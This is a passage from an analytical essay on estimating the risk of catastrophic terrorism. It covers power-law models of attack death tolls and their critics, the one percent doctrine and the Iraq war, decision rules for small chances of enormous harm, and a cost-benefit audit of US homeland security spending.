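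An exponent of 2.4 is between the two limits, so attacks above the cut-off have a finite average toll, 35 deaths, but no finite variance. This makes averages from real data unreliable. Halving the typical error in an average would take about eleven times as many observations, compared with four times as many for data with finite variance.

Whether the average is finite also bears on the claim that rare disasters account for most of the expected harm. The table applies the simple formula to different exponents. Its last column covers only deaths in attacks that kill at least ten people.

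| Density exponent | Average toll | Chance that 1,000 attacks include one that kills 3,000 | Share of expected deaths from attacks that kill at least 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 27 | 10% | 2% |
| 2.4 | 35 | 29% | 6% |
| 2.2 | 60 | 66% | 25% |
| 2.1 | 110 | 85% | 50% |
| 2.0 | no finite average | 96% | effectively all |

If the distribution's exponent is 2.4, the best estimate, catastrophic attacks cause only about 6% of expected deaths. The exponent would have to be close to 2 for such attacks to dominate expected harm. So although the distribution is heavy-tailed, the statistics of past terrorism do not by themselves show that they do.

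Some of the data do give such an exponent. Clauset and Woodard found 1.93 for international attacks, in which the attackers and their target come from different countries. Clauset and colleagues found values around 2 for the first thirty years of their data, before the database included many domestic attacks. The real average can't be infinite, because no attack can kill more people than there are. But with an exponent of 2 or less, the average depends mainly on the assumed maximum toll, and there are no observations near that maximum.

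### What other statisticians objected to

"Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events" appeared in a journal in 2013 with six comments, to which the two researchers replied. Most of the commentators admired the work, but several doubted its conclusion.

The most damaging comment concerned the cut-off, the death toll above which attacks were included in the analysis. Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a more flexible family of curves, which includes the power law and also curves that stop at some maximum toll. They estimated the chance of an attack the size of September 11 at 9% with a cut-off of ten deaths, 1% with a cut-off of 50, and nearly zero with a cut-off of 100. They doubted that the 853 attacks with more than ten deaths were comparable to September 11. They compared the problem to rainfall in the southern United States, where tropical storms cause most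 extreme downpours, so ordinary thunderstorms are a poor guide to them.

Their own results are fragile too. Only 33 attacks other than September 11 killed more than 100 people, and the curve fitted to those could plausibly have had either a firm maximum or a fairly heavy tail. Reich and Porter also found that the estimate changed much less with the cut-off if they used a plain power law. But if they are right that ordinary terrorism had almost no chance of producing an attack that size, some other process must have produced September 11. We could then learn almost nothing from thousands of smaller attacks about when that process will produce another, so calling September 11 an outlier is no reason to think another is less likely.

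Mohler (2013) raised a related problem. The cut-off is chosen to give the best overall fit, which may mean fitting the many medium-sized attacks well and the largest ones poorly. When he let the curve bend at 80 deaths for one large category of attacks, the estimated chance fell from 37% to about 4%. He also noted that an exponent of 2.4 implies a 5% chance that the worst of 994 attacks would kill more than 12,000 people, and a 1% chance that it would kill more than 37,000. If familiar kinds of attack cannot physically kill that many people, the curve must bend somewhere.

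Several of the comments concerned the method's assumption that the size of each attack is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. Attacks do cluster in time, as earthquakes do, and Schoenberg (2013) noted that death tolls could follow a power law whether or not they were independent. Clustering in time has little effect on the historical estimate, because Clauset and Woodard took the number of attacks as given. A link between sizes would matter more. If one enormous attack inspired others to attempt the same, for instance, a forty-year period without any would be more likely, for the same average number of enormous attacks.

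The distribution may also have changed. Gill (2013) doubted that terrorism had been one stable process from 1968 to 2007, because home-grown terrorism had declined sharply in Western Europe, while it had appeared in Eastern Europe after the Soviet Union collapsed. White (2013) used assassinations of American presidents to illustrate the danger of forecasting from past rates. No president had been assassinated before 1865, so a forecaster relying on history in 1864 would have expected no assassinations over the next forty years, but there were three by 1901. A forecaster in 1902 using the previous forty years would have expected about five more in the twentieth century, but there was one.

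The data also have flaws. Gill pointed out that databases mostly record attacks that took place, and leave out those that terrorists cancelled or that governments stopped and kept quiet about. Databases also use different definitions of terrorism. The broader one that Clauset and Woodard used as a check includes a 1994 massacre of 1,180 refugees in Rwanda, which is missing from their main source. Schoenberg added that deciding where one event ends and another begins is often a matter of judgement. The main database lists September 11 as three events, one for each place.

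Deaths may be the wrong measure of an attack's harm. *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013) lists this doubt among the main points of the discussion. In May 2013 two men killed a soldier on a London street, and nearly everyone in Western countries heard about it. A series of attacks in Iraq killed 449 people that month, but few people in the West paid attention. Gill thought the London attack spread more terror. If governments react to fear more than to deaths, a curve fitted to death tolls leaves out much of the harm, including the cost of the response.

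Even the ranges around the estimates may be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the same resampling method on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. In four of their six tests, a range that should have contained that answer 90% of the time did so about that often. In the other two, it did so only 64% and 71% of the time.

### The reply

Clauset and Woodard (2013) replied in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events"* that their method did not require attacks to be independent, and that anyone who understood how attacks were linked could build that into it. They accepted that statisticians had no settled way to choose a cut-off or to compare curves fitted to different amounts of data. But they warned that flexible curves fit random variation in the data too closely, particularly when a high cut-off leaves few attacks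 to fit, and thought that a simple power law reduced this risk somewhat.

They also preferred the power law because it was the only one of these curves with a published explanation. Clauset and colleagues had proposed it in 2007 and called it a toy model. Terrorists who plan for longer can carry out deadlier attacks, but they also give the authorities more time to stop them. Suppose that the potential toll doubles with each month of planning, and that half of all surviving plots fail each month. Plots that reach any given toll would then be twice as common as plots that reach double that toll, which is a power law with an exponent of 2. If governments stop slightly more than half of the plots each month, the exponent is a little higher, as it is in the data.

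This explanation doesn't settle the argument, because many different processes produce power laws and nobody had checked whether real plots grow and fail at these rates. The reply is strongest on overfitting, since 33 attacks are too few to support a complicated curve. It does less to answer the objection that smaller attacks may be the wrong evidence. On balance, the study shows that September 11 was compatible with the pattern of earlier terrorism, but not that the pattern explains the attack.

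### The forecast for 2012–2021

Clauset and Woodard also estimated the chance of at least one attack that would kill 2,749 or more people between 2012 and 2021. This time they included September 11 in the data. Because they did not know how much terrorism there would be, they considered three levels.

| Curve | 400 deadly attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |
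| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 4% | 19% | 64% |

The number of attacks matters more than the choice of curve. Mohler's own forecast, based on the record since 1980, was between 1,000 and 3,000 attacks that would kill at least ten people, which fits the middle column best.

No single attack in those ten years killed 2,749 people. The Islamic State came closest in June 2014, when its fighters murdered as many as 1,700 captured cadets in Iraq. Two months later it killed thousands of Yazidis, a religious minority, over many days in many villages. If that whole campaign counts as one attack, an attack of that size may have occurred, so the result here too depends on where events begin and end, which was Schoenberg's worry.

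If the decade did pass without such an attack, that is only weak evidence about whether the forecast was right. At 2,000 attacks a year, the chance of none was 54% under the power law and 81% under the log-normal curve. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now give the log-normal curve a probability of about 60%. At 10,000 attacks a year, the evidence would be stronger, because the power law gave only a 6% chance of a decade without such an attack, and the same person should raise that probability to about 86%.

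### New kinds of weapon

A curve fitted to past attacks can describe future ones only if the same process produces both. Reich and Porter quote other statisticians' warning that an estimate beyond the range of the data "requires an act of faith" in the model. Without September 11, the largest attack in the data killed about 500 people. An estimate for 2,749 deaths extends the curve to between five and six times that number, and an estimate for a million extends it to 2,000 times that number, a toll no small group has had the means to cause.

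Clauset and colleagues found that the power-law pattern survived the end of the Cold War, changes in technology and the disappearance of many terrorist groups. That is a reason to expect it to survive similar changes. But no terrorist could kill a million people during that period, so the finding doesn't show whether the pattern would hold if one could.

In the toy model, an exponent of 2.4 means that 38% of plots survive each doubling of their potential toll. If a new technology let terrorists double the toll in less time, so that half of their plots survived each doubling, the exponent would fall to 2. That small change would raise catastrophic attacks' share of expected deaths from about 6% to nearly all. Better policing could instead raise the exponent.

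A new weapon could also add a danger that the old curve does not include. Between 1968 and 2007 there were about 25 attacks a year with at least ten deaths, and at the fitted average of 35 deaths each they would kill roughly 870 people a year. If a new weapon had added a 1% yearly chance of an attack that killed 100,000 people, it would have raised the expected deaths by 1,000 a year, more than doubling them. There would still have been a 67% chance of seeing no such attack in forty years, and a curve fitted to those years would then have missed the danger.

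## The one percent doctrine: treating a small chance as a certainty

In November 2001 the CIA's director, George Tenet, briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on a meeting in Kandahar, Afghanistan, shortly before September 11. Osama bin Laden and his deputy had met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a nuclear scientist whom Pakistan had dismissed in 1999 over his militant views. The journalist Ron Suskind described the briefing in a 2006 book and read the passage aloud on PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. By his account, Cheney said that if there was even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda develop a nuclear bomb, the government had to "treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response".

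Suskind is the source for these words, and his versions differ. On Democracy Now!'s *The One Percent Doctrine*, he said Cheney spoke of a 1% chance that weapons of mass destruction "have been given to terrorists". If the rule covers only a few Pakistani scientists, the natural response is to find and question them, but a rule covering any weapon that might reach any terrorist applies to every hostile government with a suspected arsenal.

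Cheney had some reason to worry. Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that bin Laden told Mahmood he already had nuclear material. Bergen considers that claim almost certainly false, but writes that the meeting showed al-Qaeda's interest in nuclear weapons and its links to scientists who seemed to share its outlook.

### The case for war in Iraq

The Bush administration's National Security Strategy of September 2002 committed the United States to act against threats "before they are fully formed", even when it did not know where or when an enemy would attack. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, argue that this was the precautionary principle under another name. The basic form of the principle holds that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction against serious or irreversible harm. Stronger forms also shift the burden of proof, so that a company must show its product is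 safe before selling it. Environmentalists usually favour the principle, but American conservatives usually oppose it, and the Bush official in charge of regulation called it "a mythical concept, perhaps like a unicorn".

The administration shifted the burden of proof in the same way. During the 1990s the United States and the UN had been responsible for finding evidence of Iraqi weapons. By early 2003 the American and British governments were arguing that Saddam Hussein had to prove he had none. It is hard to see how he could have done so, since admitting to some weapons would have raised suspicions of more, and denying everything would have looked like stonewalling. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, complained afterwards that the administration had treated "unaccounted for" as if it meant "existing".

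The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 and searched for weapons of mass destruction until January 2005 without finding the arsenal they had gone to war over. A commission appointed by President Bush concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong". A Senate committee found that the agencies had overstated most of their main judgements or lacked the evidence for them. A British inquiry found that the government's public dossier had left out warnings that the evidence was thin. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members, by Bergen's figures.

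It is less clear how far the doctrine caused the war. Suskind thinks it guided American policy from Afghanistan to Iraq. But the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron points out in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (London Review of Books) that very few of the officials who sincerely thought Iraq might have weapons of mass destruction would have put the chance as low as 1%, and that one in three or one in five would be closer. Tenet told Bush that the case was a "slam dunk". People who believed that could argue for war without a special rule for small chances. Waldron also suspects that some officials wanted the war for other reasons and lied about the weapons. The doctrine probably did more to weaken the demand for evidence than to create the belief that Iraq was dangerous, because an official who would act on a 1% chance has little reason to find out whether it is really 5% or 50%.

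Fear of underestimating a threat again also pushed the estimates up. Stern and Wiener list eight occasions between 1949 and 1998, two of them in Iraq, when a country's weapons programme turned out to be more advanced than American analysts had thought, and the September 11 attacks followed. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, saw a similar pattern in his own country's intelligence on Iraq. He wrote that analysts protect themselves by predicting the worst, because they look like heroes if they are right, and everyone is too relieved to care if they are wrong.

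Acting early still has serious defenders. Deterrence works poorly against people who are willing to die and have no territory to lose. Lee Feinstein and Anne-Marie Slaughter, two American foreign policy scholars, argued in 2004 that countries have a collective duty to stop unaccountable rulers from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. John Yoo, a former lawyer in Bush's Justice Department, wanted international law to allow preventive attacks that passed a test of costs and benefits. That test is stricter than Cheney's rule because it requires someone to estimate the probability. A UN panel agreed that prevention could sometimes justify force, but wanted the Security Council to decide, because allowing one country to attack on suspicion would mean allowing every country to do so.

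### What terrorists did in the following years

Terrorists have used unconventional weapons since 2001, but Bergen describes the results as crude and not very lethal. The deadliest terrorist attack in the United States since September 11 was a shooting at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, in which a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people. The 2001 anthrax letters killed about a tenth as many. Bergen thinks advances in AI and biology may now change this pattern.

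The war also helped create the danger it was meant to remove. Some of Saddam's former officials formed a group with members of al-Qaeda. The group used crude chemical weapons in Iraq and later became the Islamic State.

Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, warns against concluding that the threat was imaginary. American forces who entered al-Qaeda's compounds in Afghanistan found plans and laboratories, so the group had done more than talk, and its recent publications still express the same ambition. Her evidence is mainly about intent, while Bergen's is mainly about results. The two are compatible because al-Qaeda very much wanted these weapons but was bad at making them.

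The absence of a nuclear attack does not prove that 1% was too high an estimate in 2001, because an event with a 1% chance fails to happen 99 times out of 100. The stronger objection to the doctrine is that it requires a government to treat a 1% chance as a certainty even when the estimate is right.

### One suspected plot under four rules

Suppose a government believes there is a 1% chance that a foreign group is preparing an attack that would kill 100,000 people. It can do nothing, order an intensive search by police and inspectors, or go to war. The search would kill nobody and would stop 70% of such plots. The war would certainly stop the plot but would kill 5,000 people. The table uses these invented numbers to score each option under four rules, and lower scores are better.

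| Rule | Do nothing | Search | War | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1,000 | 300 | 5,000 | Search |
| One percent doctrine | 100,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 | War |
| Worst case | 100,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 | War |
| Risk aversion | 100,000 | 30,000 | 151,000 | Search |

Defenders of expected value point out that a government faces many such decisions and will lose the fewest lives over the long run by following this rule. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart apply it in their audit of American security spending.

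The one percent doctrine treats a 1% chance of an attack as 100%, so the expected deaths from the attack rise from 1,000 to 100,000. It does not scale up the harm from the war in the same way. Following the doctrine would mean going to war at a 1% chance of a real plot, though war would result in fewer expected deaths than a search only if that chance were above about 17%.

The mistake grows when a government applies the rule consistently. Suppose it has twenty separate suspicions like this one, each about a different country. Under the doctrine, it fights twenty wars, which kill 100,000 people to prevent an expected 20,000 deaths. There is an 82% chance that none of the twenty plots was real.

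Cheney's rule is sensible if treating a threat as a certainty means investigating it as urgently as if it were real, and an expected-value calculation would often lead to the same decision. Officials can argue for months about whether a probability is 1% or 3%, and a nuclear explosion would do damage beyond the deaths, including to civil liberties. In the example, the search is well worth making even at 1%, but the doctrine goes wrong when the response itself kills people.

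The worst-case rule, which philosophers call maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. It makes most sense when nobody can estimate the probabilities. Even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of worst-case thinking, allows in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that people in that position "might do well to focus on the worst case". He goes further in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defending precautions against catastrophe on the grounds that people sometimes underrate the expected value of enormous losses, and that politicians put off measures that impose burdens now but bring benefits long after they have left office.

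But what the rule recommends depends on which worst cases someone has thought of. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the war in the example starts a civil war and kills 200,000 people instead of 5,000. The worst outcome of war is then twice as bad as that of doing nothing, so the rule now forbids the war it previously recommended. If someone then imagines that doing nothing could lead to two attacks and 300,000 deaths, the rule recommends war again. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* makes this objection to the precautionary principle in general, arguing that it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction".

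### Is one large disaster worse than many small ones?

Risk-averse rules keep the probabilities but count a large disaster as worse than many small ones with the same total number of deaths. The physicist Adrian Kent makes the case for them in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), using the example of a particle collider in New York State that some people feared might destroy the Earth through a hypothetical process. A group of physicists argued that the chance of this during the collider's ten-year life was less than 2 in 100 million, and called that bound safe. Kent multiplied the bound by the world's population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. He thought it clear that nobody would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a European panel on the subject called his multiplication "absurd".

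Kent thinks expected deaths, if anything, understate the danger. He assumes that losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one, and that a rational society would rather accept a sure loss than a gamble with the same average. It follows that a tiny chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number. He compares the collider with British rules for nuclear waste, which capped the yearly chance of killing about five people at one in a million. An equally strict limit on killing everyone would require a yearly risk below about one in a million billion, and counting the people who would never be born would make the limit ten million times stricter. He adds that the physicists had calculated an upper bound and that the real risk might well be zero.

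Kent also answered several objections. One was that the experiment has benefits. He accepted that benefits might justify running a risk, but not calling it negligible. Another was that asteroids already pose a larger risk of extinction. He replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

The bottom row of the table uses a rule of this kind, which measures how bad a disaster is by raising its death toll to the power 1.4. I chose 1.4 because it gives the attack 100 times the weight it has under expected value, the same increase the doctrine gives it.

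But because 5,000 deaths are also a disaster, the same rule makes the war count about thirty times as much, and the search comes out best. Stronger risk aversion can change the answer. If the power is 2, so that a disaster ten times as deadly is a hundred times as bad, war comes out narrowly better than the search. Kent's argument is more useful for a collider, where cancelling the experiment kills nobody, than for a choice in which every option might kill people.

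### Fear, and the risks of precaution

Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for the mistake of reacting to how bad an outcome would be, and hardly at all to how likely it is. A person might reasonably pay $100 to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing $900, because people dislike risk. But if the same person would also pay $100 when the risk is one in 100,000, they are neglecting probability. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* describes two experiments that found this kind of insensitivity. In one, people would pay about the same amount to remove a vividly described cancer risk from drinking water even when the risk was ten times larger. In the other, people wanted the same payment to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether the chance of the shock was 1% or 100%.

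Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, argues that terrorists understand well that people neglect probability, and can cause fear out of all proportion to the expected harm. He doesn't think people always ignore probability. Frequent flyers, for example, will put up with less delay than other passengers to reduce a small risk of disaster, presumably because they feel the burden of each extra queue. Neglecting probability can also make people dismiss a risk they ought to take seriously.

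Before Suskind's book appeared, Sunstein wrote that it is "not fully rational" to treat a 1% chance as equivalent to a 99% chance. Cheney's rule makes doing so a deliberate policy. People who neglect probability by mistake may correct themselves when they see the numbers, but officials following Cheney's rule are supposed to disregard the numbers even when they have them.

Sunstein also objects that precautions create risks of their own, which he calls substitute risks. A long safety review may keep a dangerous drug off the market, but people also die while waiting for a good one. Waldron, who reviewed Sunstein's book on the subject, describes how American officials came to suspect that al-Qaeda was hiding the coordinates of its targets inside digital images, and at various times in 2003 they filled Grand Central Station in New York with soldiers. The suspicion was almost entirely unfounded.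 Waldron also argues that the doctrine would justify torture. If torture is permissible when a prisoner certainly knows where a bomb is, and a 1% chance counts as a certainty, then torture is also permissible when there is a 1% chance that he knows.

Waldron's main objection to Sunstein is that adding up costs and benefits takes too little account of who bears them. The same objection applies to the invented example, where the 100,000 people at risk from the plot live in one country, and most of the 5,000 whom the war would kill live in another and have done nothing wrong. Many people would think a favourable total is not nearly enough reason to kill them.

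Stern and Wiener support precaution, but they want officials, before adopting a measure, to estimate all the risks it would reduce or increase, including how terrorists might adapt. A White House office already reviews expensive health and environmental rules this way, and Stern and Wiener propose a similar one for counterterrorism. Secrecy and haste would make the new office's work harder, but a war is at least as consequential as a pollution limit, so it merits review too.

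### When the expected harm is infinite

We can compare expected harms only if they are finite, and under a power law with an exponent of 2 or less, the average death toll is infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman published a related result, which he called the dismal theorem, in a 2009 paper on climate change. His result is stranger than the power-law case because the expected harm is infinite even though people cannot lose more than everything they have.

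Weitzman began with the standard economic assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. In a common version, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable to people when their consumption halves, and sixteen times as valuable when it halves again. Its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

He then considered how little anyone knows about extreme outcomes. If the size of future losses follows a bell curve, but people have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations, the true curve may be wider than they think. Allowing for that possibility produces a distribution with a heavier tail, in which the probability of a loss falls much more slowly as the loss gets larger.

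The result depends on whether the chance falls faster than the value rises. Suppose the chance that consumption halves n times is proportional to 1/n⁴. Going from ten halvings to eleven cuts the chance by 32% but makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. The eleventh halving therefore adds 2.7 times as much to the dollar's expected value as the tenth did, later ones add still more, and the total grows without limit. If the chances followed a bell curve of known width, they would eventually shrink faster than the value grew, and the total would be finite. In Weitzman's model the total is unlimited, so people should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today for one guaranteed extra dollar in the future.

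William Nordhaus, another economist who worked on climate change, objected that the theorem produces an infinite result only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He also thought the theorem proved too much, because asteroids, pandemics and several other dangers might all have heavy tails, and a society cannot spend without limit on each of them. Robert Pindyck showed that if the value of an extra dollar has any ceiling, a distribution with a thin tail can sometimes justify as much spending as one with a heavy tail.

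The theorem also does not apply directly to real policies, because it concerns a dollar that is certain to arrive, which no government can guarantee. A war or a surveillance programme may fail or make things worse, and its own consequences may have a heavy tail.

Weitzman took the theorem as a warning that the answer may depend on assumptions about extreme outcomes that nobody can check, not as a reason for society to spend everything it has. In the example, ending the sum at twenty halvings instead of ten makes the total more than 50,000 times larger, and nobody has observed a civilisation at either level. The criticisms make the total finite, but it is still sensitive to these assumptions. Estimates of the harm from terrorism have the same weakness if the power law's exponent is 2 or less.

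### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Relying on expected value can lead to strange decisions even when every number is finite. Suppose a stranger telephones a minister and demands $1,000, threatening otherwise to kill a trillion trillion people by means unknown to science. The minister thinks the chance that this is true is one in a hundred billion billion. That still gives 10,000 expected deaths, so on expected value the minister should pay. If the minister becomes more doubtful, the caller can name a bigger number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that even the tiniest chance of an outcome can outweigh a guaranteed benefit if the stakes are large enough.

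Cheney's case differs from a Pascal's mugging because the threat was physically possible and one percent is a large probability by comparison, higher than that of many risks governments spend money on every day. An expected-value calculation can handle such a case. The method becomes unreliable when someone argues for a drastic measure by multiplying a very small probability that nobody has measured by a very large harm.

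One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day, a risk such men did not worry about. But small risks add up. A thousand independent plots, each with a one in 100,000 chance of success, together have about a 1% chance of producing an attack. A government that applied Buffon's threshold to each plot separately would ignore them all.

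Another remedy is to limit how bad an outcome can be. Suppose the badness of a disaster rises with the death toll but levels off towards the equivalent of ten million deaths. The caller's threat then counts for almost nothing, however many victims he names. But the limit also shrinks some differences that seem important. Under one simple formula of this kind, raising a disaster's death toll from one billion to two billion makes it worse by the equivalent of only about 49,000 deaths. This remedy also conflicts with Kent's view that each further death should count for at least as much as the one before.

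A less drastic answer is to count the remote risks of the precaution as well. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out. Paying the caller might likewise encourage him, or finance something worse. This argument works only when nobody has reason to think one choice is more dangerous than the other, and in counterterrorism there is usually some evidence on one side.

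Some philosophers reluctantly accept fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson defended it in 2022, and part of the case for it is a series of small steps. A 99% chance of saving a million people seems better than saving a thousand for certain, and a slightly smaller chance of saving a billion seems better again. If each step cuts the chance by 1% and multiplies the number of lives by a thousand, then after 2,000 steps the chance is about two in a billion. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to say which step was a mistake, and none of them looks like one. I doubt that this should persuade a minister to pay the caller, but it explains why every solution to the problem has an unwelcome consequence.

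### When the estimate itself may be wrong

A more practical problem with very small probabilities is that the reasoning behind them may be faulty. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk about collider safety, but the chance that an argument contains an error is far larger than that.

Ord and colleagues put the point in a formula:

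**chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)**

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and gives the catastrophe only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it does. Multiplying the two gives a one-in-a-million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. The reader's total estimate is therefore about a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

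It is generous to assume that only one in a thousand scientific arguments is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Good scientists can also be wrong because of something nobody knows yet. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because radioactivity, which heats it from within, was still unknown. One influential safety argument for the New York collider had around 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, much larger than the risk the argument reported. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found a gap in the reasoning. They repaired it, and the estimated risk was still very low.

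An estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall, so the possibility of error should raise it, even if an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree that their own argument could also be wrong, but calculate that even if there were a 90% chance of that, the reader of the report should still raise one in a billion to about one in ten million.

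This gives little support to the one percent doctrine, because adding one in a million to a 1% estimate makes no difference. The argument does count against the claim that the chance of catastrophic terrorism is one in a billion and therefore not worth thinking about.

Allowing for the chance that evidence is unsound also weakens claims of near-certainty. Suppose Iraq was 99% likely to have weapons of mass destruction if the evidence for them was sound, but only 20% likely if it was not. If there was a 30% chance that the evidence was unsound, the overall probability was about 75%. That is well short of near-certainty, and it leaves open whether Saddam would have given such weapons to terrorists.

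Ord and colleagues recommend that one team try to produce an objective estimate while a "red team" tries to show that there is a danger, and that each team criticise the other's work. For Iraq, the red team would have needed to argue against the danger, because the accepted view was that it was real. The Senate committee found that the intelligence agencies had not used red teams.

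## An audit of US homeland security: do rare disasters change the sum?

Annual spending by American governments on domestic counterterrorism rose from about $25 billion before September 11, 2001, to about $100 billion a decade later. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) asks whether the extra safety was worth the money, and concludes that overall it was not. It considers the more common question, whether the increase made the country safer, to be the wrong one, because even a single guard at one building makes a country safer.

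Their conclusion depends mainly on the kind of attack terrorists usually manage. Someone who fears an attack that kills a million people could accept all their arithmetic and still think that preventing one such attack would justify all the spending.

### The break-even calculation

The method has four variables: the cost of a security measure, the chance of a successful attack without it, the losses such an attack would cause, and the share of the risk that the measure removes. The last three give the benefit:

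**benefit = chance of a successful attack × losses in the attack × reduction in risk**

Nobody knows the chance of an attack, so Mueller and Stewart used break-even analysis. They set the benefit equal to the cost and worked out how many attacks a year there would have to be for the money to be well spent.

They counted only the increase in spending since 2001 as the cost. Each year, federal agencies were spending $50 billion more on homeland security, intelligence agencies $15 billion more, and state and local governments $10 billion more, a total of $75 billion. They assumed that the older measures and a more watchful public removed 50% of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45%. They set the loss from an attack at $100 million, which they considered high for a small attack. Their example was the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square, New York, in 2010.

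**$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year**

Mueller and Stewart (2011) wrote in *Terror, Security, and Money*, a conference version of the work, that the spending would have to stop 1,667 "Times-Square type attacks" every year, or more than four a day.

This wording is slightly wrong. By their own formula, 1,667 is the number of attacks that would succeed each year with no security at all. The older measures would stop 833 of them and the new spending would have to stop 750, leaving 83 that succeed. At $100 million each, the 750 attacks come to $75 billion. The new spending would still have to stop two attacks a day, so the correction does little to help the case for it.

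Mueller and Stewart's later estimate of the loss makes more difference. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014) puts the likely damage from the Times Square bomb at around $500 million, about the same as the damage from the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. That bombing killed three people, but the hunt for the bombers lasted nearly four days and closed many businesses. With a loss of $500 million, the 2011 formula requires 333 attacks a year instead of 1,667. The 2014 version also assumes that the new spending removes 50% of the risk.

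| Loss per attack | Example | Attacks a year without security, 45% reduction | The same, 50% reduction | Attacks a year the new spending must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | 1,667 | 1,500 | 750 |
| $500 million | Boston bombing, 2013 | 333 | 300 | 150 |
| $5 billion | London bombings, 2005 | 33 | 30 | 15 |
| $200 billion | September 11, 2001 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
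| $5 trillion | Nuclear explosion in a crowded city | 0.033 | 0.03 | 0.015 |

In 2011 Mueller and Stewart wrote that, to justify the new spending, an attack like September 11 would have to happen "more than once a year" without the new measures. But their formula gives 0.83 a year, or one every 14 months. The new measures would have to prevent one every 32 months. Even this lower rate is hard to believe, since an attack of that size has happened once.

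### How firm the inputs are

The reduction in risk is an assumption, which Mueller and Stewart meant to be generous because governments usually adopt the cheapest and most effective measures first. They also noted that passengers and crew stopped two attempts to bomb airliners, in 2001 and 2009, and that a street vendor raised the alarm in Times Square. Michael Sheehan, a former New York counterterrorism official, thought the big successes after 2001 had little to do with the new programmes. Even if the new spending had removed all the risk, it would have broken even only if there would otherwise have been 750 attacks a year, each costing $100 million.

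The cost estimate is probably too low. It leaves out private companies' spending, the time passengers lose at airports, and other losses to the economy. Adding the items that Mueller and Stewart list for 2009 brings the yearly total to about $132 billion, excluding the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. One of those items is the estimated 500 extra road deaths a year that result when airport delays lead some people to drive instead of fly. Terrorists killed far fewer Americans than that in a typical year after 2001.

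Money that a government spends on security also can't be spent elsewhere. Mueller and Stewart cite a group of experts who thought that $2 billion spent on vaccination and nutrition in poor countries could save more than 1.5 million lives. A government may reasonably care more about its own citizens, but the difference in lives saved is so large that it would have to care about them vastly more to justify spending the money on security instead.

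Defenders of the spending can reply that attacks are rare because the spending works. Cheney claimed in 2009 that the measures taken after September 11 had saved perhaps hundreds of thousands of lives. Mueller and Stewart's *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018) examined 124 plots by Islamist extremists to commit violence in the United States between September 11 and the end of 2017. The authorities had stopped 97 of them. Most of the plotters were so inept that Mueller and Stewart thought the yearly death toll would have risen from six to perhaps 12 or 18 if nobody had intervened.

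Officials often say that they have also stopped plots they cannot discuss. Dana Priest, a reporter for The Washington Post, asked them for examples, even in the most general terms, and got none. Marc Sageman, a former intelligence officer with access to secret material, said he had seen no significant plot that the government had stopped and kept secret. This is good evidence about plots that somebody discovered, but it doesn't show how many people never began one because they expected to be caught.

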